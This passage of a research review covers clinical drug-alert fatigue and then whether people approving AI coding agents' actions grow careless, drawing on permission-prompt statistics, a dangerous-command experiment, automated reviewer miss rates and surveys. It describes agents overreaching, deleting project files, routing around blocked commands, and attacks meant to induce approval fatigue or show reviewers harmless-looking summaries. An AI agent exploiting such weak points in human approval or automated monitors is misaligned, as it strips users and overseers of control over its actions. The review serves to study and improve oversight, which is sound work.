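The last of these alternatives requires the software to use data about the patient as well as the two drugs. For example, it could suppress the alert for a drug pair that raises potassium if a recent blood test showed a normal level. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly try to reduce alert fatigue by using laboratory results or other patient data in this way, or by limiting the database to severe or clinically relevant interactions.

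A simpler approach is to display the patient's test results in the alert and leave the judgement to the clinician. The review *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a six-month randomised trial of this in primary care, with 2,140 interaction alerts. Physicians accepted fewer alerts when the alert displayed the patient's potassium level. This could be an improvement if most of the patients had normal potassium, because physicians would then have had a good reason to continue with the order, but we can't tell from acceptance rates alone. Across the review, displaying laboratory values raised acceptance in some studies and lowered it in others.

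The Japanese researchers propose temporarily silencing an alert when the same physician has already overridden it for the same patient and drugs. This would remove many of the repeated alerts that Ancker and colleagues counted. However, the patient's condition may have changed since the override, or the physician may have been wrong the first time.

### Making the alert easier to use

A hospital can also keep its alerts and make them clearer. Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, with 20 prescribers from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The prescribers worked through three fictional patients' cases in a copy of the department's records system, once with the original alerts and once with redesigned ones, at least two weeks apart. Half started with the redesigned alerts.

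The original software could hide part of a message below the visible area, and it showed overridden alerts again when the prescriber signed the order. The new version showed all the alerts about an order in one table, immediately after the prescriber entered the order. The box expanded so that prescribers didn't have to scroll, and its heading named the drug. The designers also put more space between the buttons to prevent accidental clicks.

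They decided against the standard signal words "danger", "warning" and "caution" because these could mislead. The danger of a drug combination often depends on facts about the patient that the software doesn't have. They used labels for the type of hazard instead, such as "adverse reaction". The missing patient information is also a problem for tiering, which assigns a severity to a pair of drugs before anyone has considered the patient.

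| Median per prescriber | Original alerts | Redesigned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors | 4 | 2 |
| Time to resolve the alerts in one case | 85 seconds | 56 seconds |

Russ and colleagues counted an error when a prescriber ignored a valid alert or acted on an inappropriate one, so a design that only made prescribers more likely to follow alerts would not have scored well. Prescribers also worked faster with the new design, although they had used the old one for at least a year and had received no training on the new one.

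The experiment can't show which of the changes helped, because the designers made them all at once. It also can't show whether the benefit would last. The prescribers had seen the original alerts many times but had never seen the new ones, so some of the improvement could have come from the unfamiliar appearance. They also knew that the study was comparing two designs. In the news release from the Indiana University School of Medicine (2014), Russ says that the number of errors was still too high. According to the release, displaying an alert again in the same ordering session did little to reduce errors.

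Alerts that interrupt clinicians appear to work better than alerts that don't, at least in the short term. Russ and colleagues cite a simulation in which prescribers made 3.6 times as many errors with alerts they could ignore as with alerts they had to respond to. They also cite two randomised trials in which non-interruptive reminders to order laboratory tests worked no better than no reminder. If hospitals stop minor alerts from interrupting, clinicians will therefore probably miss many of them. That trade-off is reasonable if it makes the serious alerts more effective.

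### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain and colleagues' review found that matching alerts to the roles of prescribers and pharmacists was the only alternative to the most common design, a pop-up that interrupts prescribers, that appeared to increase their acceptance of alerts. For instance, the software can send some alerts to a pharmacist, who contacts the prescriber only if there is a problem. Prescribers accepted the interrupting pop-up least often of all the designs. Two other popular alternatives, requiring a reason for an override and providing shortcuts for common corrections, did not appear to help.

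The review offers several possible explanations. A pharmacist may deliver the advice more tactfully than a pop-up, and delegating the check leaves the prescriber with less to think about. It is also hard for software to tell which alerts are relevant, whereas a pharmacist can look at the patient's record and discard false alarms. The warnings that reach the prescriber should therefore have a higher positive predictive value.

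A phone call from a pharmacist doesn't guarantee a response. Such calls were standard practice in the Pennsylvania trial, and clinicians gave the desired response in only 13.5% of cases, although the ten-minute limit may make this figure too low. Pharmacists can also become overloaded. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a study of 2.4 million interaction alerts in which pharmacists initially accepted only 4.9%. They accepted 15.6% after the hospital deactivated some of the alerts, but the deactivation alone could explain the rise. Sending every alert to pharmacists without removing any would mainly shift the work of dismissing false ones to them.

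### Benefits despite high override rates

Clinicians override most alerts, but most studies find that alerts improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). Seven of the ten or eleven studies that examined patient outcomes (the paper gives both totals) found that patients benefited too, for example through shorter stays in intensive care, fewer falls or less kidney damage.

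Interaction alerts did less well than most other types:

| Type of alert | Studies in which prescribing improved |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 4 of 4 |
| Preferred or restricted drugs | 8 of 9 |
| Dose outside the normal range | 6 of 7 |
| Drug unsuitable given a laboratory result | 9 of 11 |
| Drug interaction | 5 of 10 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 4 of 8 |

Differences between the studies could explain some of this pattern, and only a few studies covered each type of alert. Still, an alert based on a laboratory result uses information about the patient, while a drug interaction alert is often based only on the two drugs.

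Alerts can help even when clinicians override most of them, because the override rate is a share of the alerts shown, while the benefit is measured against prescribing without alerts. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year would receive a dangerous combination if there were no alerts. If clinicians override 90% of the alerts about it, 100 patients avoid the combination, which makes it 10% less common. Allergy alerts are a real example, since all four studies of them in the review found a benefit, even though *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* cites override rates of 69% and 91%.

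Some benefits don't appear in the acceptance rate, such as a blood test that a clinician orders after overriding an alert. Clinicians may also learn from alerts to stop prescribing two drugs together, so no alert appears. More of the remaining alerts would then be for patients who have a good reason to take both drugs, and the override rate would rise because the alerts had worked.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* supports this explanation. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant, or the physicians were already dealing with the problem, for example by monitoring blood tests. Of the alerts that recommended a different dose, only one in fifty warranted a change. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have already changed prescribing as intended, and cite earlier work in which one class of interaction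 alert became less common after the system was introduced. But the study can't rule out that physicians would have monitored these patients just as well without the alerts.

The favourable results also come partly from weak studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes, which matter when a hospital compares one period with the next. All four studies of non-interruptive alerts had positive results, but none was randomised. Studies with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published.

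Counting studies this way gives small and large improvements in prescribing equal weight, and it can hide harm. For example, the Pennsylvania trial is one of the five studies in which interaction alerts improved prescribing, even though an ethics board stopped it. A randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units provides stronger support for the alerts. According to the review, they reduced prescribing of high-risk drug combinations and shortened patients' stays. The trial is also one of only two randomised trials in the review that concealed allocation, so the people enrolling participants couldn't predict which group the next one would join.

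## Do people who approve AI agents' actions become less careful?

They probably do, but it is uncertain how much less careful they become and whether repetition is the reason. Users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt, and experienced users more often let the agent act without asking. In a large experiment run for Anthropic, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they let most dangerous commands through even at the start. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

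### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and inferred that many users were clicking by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people have become less careful, just as a high override rate doesn't show that physicians are careless. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who refuses only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, barely fewer than someone who approves everything unread. Claude Code users refused 3%, far more than either. They may have refused many harmless commands because they wanted the work done differently, so even the refusals are weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

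The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but Anthropic released new models between the two reports, and a better agent proposes fewer commands that users should refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, such as the approach and the amount of work. The rejections do show that users still read some of what the agent shows them.

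### Turning the prompts off

Many users no longer see a prompt for most commands. They can write allow-rules, which tell Claude Code to run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. These are apparently shares of all active users, since they add up to nearly 49.5%. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

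Setting an allow-rule differs from clicking carelessly because the user decides in advance not to look. That may be sensible when working on a disposable copy of a project. But a person who clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of one prompt also gives up the chance to refuse later commands covered by the rule, including ones they would have recognised as dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users' supervision of AI agents changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy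 in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which newcomers check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who no longer approve individual actions are still supervising the agent.

The figures have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some newcomers may not have known they could turn it off. They also had less need to interrupt, since they could refuse an action at the prompt. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more work that might need an interruption, so interruptions per turn could rise even if people watched less closely. Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is irreversible, because the agent may, for example, have deleted files before the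 user notices.

### An experiment with a dangerous command

Usage data can't show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic's August experiment avoided this problem by inserting a dangerous command itself. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

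Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated classifier, on the same commands.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

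| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise were apparently hard for people too. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

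The experiment had the advantage of testing a known danger, and its sample was large enough that chance could move the testers' overall result by only about two percentage points either way. But Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, so the company had an interest in it. The announcement also leaves out details that matter for interpreting the result.

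One missing figure is how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands. This matters because an approver that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by Anthropic's employees, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

The same evaluation included a harder test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Developers who remember what they asked for should be better at judging consent, but a test using a command that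 is dangerous in any context wouldn't show this advantage.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August result doesn't contradict this, because it compares the classifier with how paid testers performed rather than how well a careful reviewer could.

### Why so many testers missed it

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged anything they cared about. They may also have assumed that a company's test environment was safe, as many participants did in laboratory studies of browser warnings. Some may have wanted to finish the coding task quickly, and others may not have known enough to recognise that the command was destructive. Developers might catch more than 13.6% of destructive commands on their own computers. None of these factors would affect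 the classifier, so the experiment probably exaggerates its advantage over developers working on their own projects.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

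This result comes from real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow that advice will use it where serious harm is most likely. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to all Claude Code sessions. The comparison therefore can't show how much harm came from careless approval.

### The decline during a session

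The most direct evidence that people approving agents' actions become less careful is that refusals fell from about 17% to about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, if the prompt appeared halfway through the available time, testers who approved everything immediately might have been on their fiftieth prompt, and those who read carefully only on their twentieth. The late group would then contain more careless people, so refusals would appear to fall with the number of prompts even if nobody had become less careful.

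Random placement would remove most of this problem as long as testers reached the assigned position, but it wouldn't isolate habituation. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has also worked longer, neared the end of the task and seen the agent behave safely about fifty times.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group either. If no group had a refusal rate above 17%, the late group had at most about 300 testers, because a larger group would have pulled the average below 13.6%. The 5% figure then represents about 15 refusals or fewer, so it is much less precise than the overall result.

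The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, the group would still have refused only 17% of dangerous commands, instead of 13.6%. Habituation could also have contributed to the early testers' misses, since it is fastest in the first few repetitions and some testers may have been used to such prompts before the study. But lack of motivation or knowledge could explain those misses equally well.

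### Reviews of agents' code

People also check an agent's finished work. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

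The researchers divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median wait before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

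The wait runs from when the agent submits the code to when the reviewer responds, so it includes time when nobody was looking at the code. The longer wait therefore doesn't mean that people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog or gave agents' code a low priority.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code deserved more trust. They may have had more work and approved code to clear the backlog. Or they may have become habituated and started to approve by reflex. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly.

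The number of comments is a weak measure of how carefully people inspect code, though. Someone who reads a flawless change line by line has nothing to comment on, so comments would also fall if the code improved. GitHub records each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. Reviewers usually write less when they approve than when they comment, so approvals and comments would tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

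Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality over time, which they acknowledge as a crucial limitation. The agents received updates in 2025, and better code would justify more approvals. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work, but size is a poor guide to quality.

The researchers also looked at code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often. Reviewers hadn't become lenient towards everyone. That doesn't make habituation a likelier explanation than earned trust, because either could apply to agents' code alone.

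A further analysis suggests that approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. That would be evidence against the rise being due to better agents, since an update reaches new and experienced reviewers at the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate with as few as ten reviews per person. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks and so received better code.

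Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests. Reviewing code differs from approving a command, since the changes are already visible and the reviewer can return to them later. The study is therefore evidence that people change how they treat agents' work, but it provides little evidence about how carefully they read permission prompts.

### What developers say about their own approvals

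In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about reviewing AI agents' code and approving their actions. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost the same, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review evidently doesn't make people careful about approving actions.

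Developers reviewed some types of action more closely than others. Only 21% often skipped close review before approving requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. This suggests that they had not stopped looking at the prompts altogether.

Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve more freely run into more incidents, or perhaps they feel able to correct mistakes afterwards.

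This survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone became less careful. Wu and colleagues leave it to future research to test the hypothesis that people review less closely as requests accumulate. They also point out that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without close review.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people may be unaware that they have become less careful or unwilling to admit it.

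The answers to other questions are reassuring but inconsistent. For example, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default.

Interviewees gave several reasons for reading less:

- **Familiarity.** One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept being similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".
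- **Volume.** The same person said there were too many requests to go through.
- **Deadlines.** Another interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.
- **A protected environment.** Some paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can damage.

The first reason could describe habituation, or a decision based on earlier requests having been harmless. The last reason is clearly a judgement about risk. In addition, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. These answers are reports of what people believe they do, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment might have said the same about themselves.

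One interviewee, however, became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In addition, 22.4% of survey respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask every time.

### When approval failed to prevent damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without approval. The way users reviewed agents' actions contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports.

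In 80 of these, the user had set actions to be approved automatically. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In one case, a user switched off deletion protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, so no warning appeared when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 31 reports, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the program could do anything, and the prompt doesn't show its contents. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the file. People who learn that prompts rarely contain useful information have a good reason to stop reading them, even without habituation.

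The reports can't show how common any of this is, because people publish stories about disasters more often than about commands they refused in time. An AI agent also did much of the classification, which the researchers then reviewed. In 185 reports, user review wasn't listed as a cause. The agent's model or the software around it was often at fault, so inattentive approval is only one of several causes of damage to files.

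### Habituation, earned trust or time pressure

Earned trust explains much of the behaviour in the usage data. People give an agent more freedom after seeing it do good work, and they change its settings deliberately. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Several people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described the same reasoning. One checked the agent's work at first, then decided to leave it alone because it was doing a good job.

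People can be right to trust an AI agent in general and still approve a harmful action. A long run of harmless approval prompts is weak evidence that the next one is harmless, as with drug alerts that keep turning out to be false.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested how people respond when they learn that an agent makes mistakes. They gave 36 participants six programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious error and one with a hidden error that passed the automatic checks. After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had done.

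Participants found and fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second. Habituation alone would have lowered their success rate. The feedback may have taught them to trust the agent less, though by then they also had more practice with the software. People can evidently become more careful when they see the results of their decisions, which rarely happens with permission prompts.

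The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after the obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but it fits the accounts of junior doctors who became careful after an error and then relaxed when nothing else went wrong.

Participants were also poor judges of their own vigilance. When they missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Surveys in which developers say they read the important requests carefully may therefore be unreliable. This overconfidence also suggests that not all inattention comes from a conscious decision to trust the agent. Some interviewees knew they were checking less, while others realised it only after something had gone wrong.

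Time pressure probably contributes too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22), and either could cause the other. Time pressure can explain why people read little on a busy day, but it can explain a decline during a session only if it grows during that session.

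Habituation remains a plausible cause of the decline in Anthropic's experiment, because the prompts looked alike and came in quick succession, the conditions in which habituation develops fastest. However, none of these studies measured how long people looked at a prompt, and none varied the number of prompts while keeping session length and the agent's record the same. The evidence that people deliberately hand over approvals is therefore stronger than the evidence that repetition dulls their attention.

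*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A user who trusts an agent because it has behaved well for months has no evidence about what it will do after someone hijacks it.

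## What do the older findings predict for agent approvals, and which remedies have been tested?

Research on drug alerts, browser warnings and permission dialogs suggests five predictions about how people approve AI agents' actions. Researchers have partly tested three of them, but the other two, on look-alike prompts and varied designs, appear to be untested for agents. Among the remedies, automated reviewers have the best results, though most of those results come from the company that sells the reviewer. Scheduled checks and clearer records have saved people time but have not clearly made them better at stopping harmful actions.

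### Five predictions

| Prediction | Status for agents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People scrutinise prompts less as the prompts repeat | Partly tested | Refusals fell during long sessions, but the cause is uncertain |
| Routine prompts weaken attention to rare dangerous ones that look alike | Untested | No comparison of look-alike and distinctive prompts |
| People pay more attention when prompts are fewer and riskier | Partly tested | One short experiment found no improvement in decisions |
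| Varying a prompt's appearance slows the decline | Untested | The experiments with agents kept one design |
| Hard stops prevent dangerous actions but block legitimate work | Partly tested | Users' "never" rules did both in a simulation |

The prediction about repetition has the most support. In the experiment with paid testers, refusals of a dangerous command fell during long sessions, but repetition may not have been the cause. A full test would vary only the number of prompts.

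If habituation generalises, approving fifty harmless commands should make people less likely to notice a dangerous one in the same box. Anthropic put its testers in this situation by replacing only the text of one prompt, and most of them approved the command. However, no tester saw the command in a box that looked different, so the experiment can't show whether the resemblance to earlier prompts mattered. The study of notifications that imitated Firefox dialogs made that comparison. A similar study of agents could show participants a run of routine prompts, then show half of them the dangerous command in the usual box and half in a distinctive one.

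Polymorphic warnings prevented about two thirds of the fall in adherence in the three-week app-store experiment. This experiment is the closest older parallel to agent approvals because the list of permissions changed with each app. But the students saw only about 70 warnings in three weeks, and a developer can face that many prompts in a day. At that rate, even the experiment's 16 warning designs might soon become familiar.

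### How agent prompts differ from older warnings

A certificate warning has much the same text every time, so a person who has read it once loses little by skimming it later. An agent's permission prompt also looks familiar, but the command inside is often new, which makes skimming more dangerous. Because habituation is partly specific to the stimulus, new text might also slow it, but only if people look long enough to notice the change. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they checked the file named in a request, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title.

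Paying attention doesn't help if the prompt lacks the information that matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses pairs of tasks to demonstrate the difficulty. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, but in the twin the command calls a different tool. Someone who reads only the command can't tell the two tasks apart, however careful they are, and making them retype it, as in the forced-attention dialogs, wouldn't help.

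Agent prompts also differ in what their appearance reveals about risk. Bayes' rule shows how much a prompt should change a person's estimate of the danger:

odds of danger after a prompt = odds before × P(prompt | dangerous) / P(prompt | safe)

In the earlier invented example of drug orders, an alert multiplied the odds of danger by nine. If an agent asks before every action, a prompt is certain to appear whether the action is dangerous or safe. Its appearance therefore doesn't change the odds, and the user has to rely entirely on its content.

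A mistaken refusal usually does less harm when it blocks a coding agent than when it delays a patient's treatment. In the Pennsylvania hard-stop trial, the alert delayed drugs by up to three days. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way to continue. But an agent may also look for another way to do something that the user meant to forbid altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

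### An experiment with three permission designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better if they set rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were required for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

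One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight required actions to run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

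| | Approving every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants who could set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

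The "ask" rules alone don't explain why the rule-setters did worst, because people asked to approve every action were also prompted about all the overreach. If the rule-setters had refused prompted overreach as often as those people did, they would have blocked about 61% of it. Instead, they approved each of the seven overreach actions at a higher rate than either of the other groups.

Yan's experiment can't show why the approval rate was higher. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the system was already protecting them. Stated preferences were a poor guide to later decisions. Before the simulated day, participants had judged some examples of what the assistant might do. The rule-setters later received 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

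Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among the participants who were originally randomized, though only 16 of them had set rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, setting rules was reliably worse than approving every action, but not reliably worse than automated review.

The automated-review group tests whether people pay more attention to fewer, riskier prompts. Seven of its 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who approved everything. The published averages imply that its participants took about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8. They may have looked more carefully, but the model had also removed many of the easy cases, which alone would raise the average.

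Either way, their decisions didn't improve. They approved overreach slightly more often than the people who saw every action, but with 78 participants in the two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions in both groups, so people may not have realised that the model had singled out these actions.

"Never" rules worked as hard stops. Participants set 16 of them, which blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 actions that the day's goals required. Ten of the rules covered private information, where both actions in the study were overreach, so these rules could not block a required action. The other six blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. Hard stops therefore worked well for a category with no legitimate actions and badly for categories that contained both legitimate actions and overreach, though six rules are very little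 evidence.

### Why the results don't transfer directly to dangerous commands

People who were asked to approve each action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Differences between the studies could explain this gap, so it doesn't show that ordinary users are more careful than professional testers. Nearly two in five of the assistant's actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants often saw something to refuse and had little reason to conclude that prompts are always harmless. Their session also ended well before 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

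Yan's prompts were also easier to understand because they described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. A shell command may be hard to interpret even for a developer, unlike an offer to buy a lounge pass.

Overreach is also not always harmful. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many travellers would welcome it. The blocking rate therefore reflects what people wanted as well as how carefully they read. Anthropic's experiment has less of this problem because its inserted command was clearly dangerous.

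### When a filter makes approvals safer

A filter that forwards only suspicious actions to a person should reduce fatigue, but it will miss some dangerous actions. Whether it improves safety depends on how much better people respond to the remaining prompts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If the agent asks for approval of every action and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, they stop 1.36 on average and let 8.64 through.

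Now suppose a filter forwards nine of the ten dangerous actions and lets the tenth run. If people catch a share h of the forwarded ones, the number that get through is

1 + 9(1 − h) = 10 − 9h

This is lower than 8.64 only if h is above about 15%. In general, let a be the share of dangerous actions that people catch when asked about everything, and r the share that the filter forwards. The filter makes approvals safer when

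h > a / r

| Share of forwarded dangers that people catch | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 |
| 13.6% | 8.8 |
| 17% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

If people stay exactly as careful as before, slightly more dangerous actions get through with the filter, because the filter itself misses one. Preventing fatigue alone helps very little. If people catch 17% of the dangerous actions forwarded to them, as testers did early in a session, 8.5 get through instead of 8.6. A large improvement would require people to read the forwarded prompts quite differently.

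They would have good reason to do so. If the filter also forwards 0.4% of the harmless actions, people see about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and 18% of them concern a real danger, up from 0.1%. Yan's result suggests that filtering might not be enough unless people also know why they are seeing the prompt.

A very careful reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions when asked about everything would do worse with the filter, because it forwards only 90% of them. If the filter blocks suspicious actions itself, only one dangerous action gets through, but the agent has to find a way around about 40 mistaken blocks.

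Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches 20%. In a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything. That share was lowest, at 42%, when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions.

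The simulation shows how asking about more actions could make an agent less safe, but Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It isn't evidence about real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks suspicious actions instead of forwarding each one to the user. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. In Anthropic's March 2026 test, however, it missed 17% of real overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

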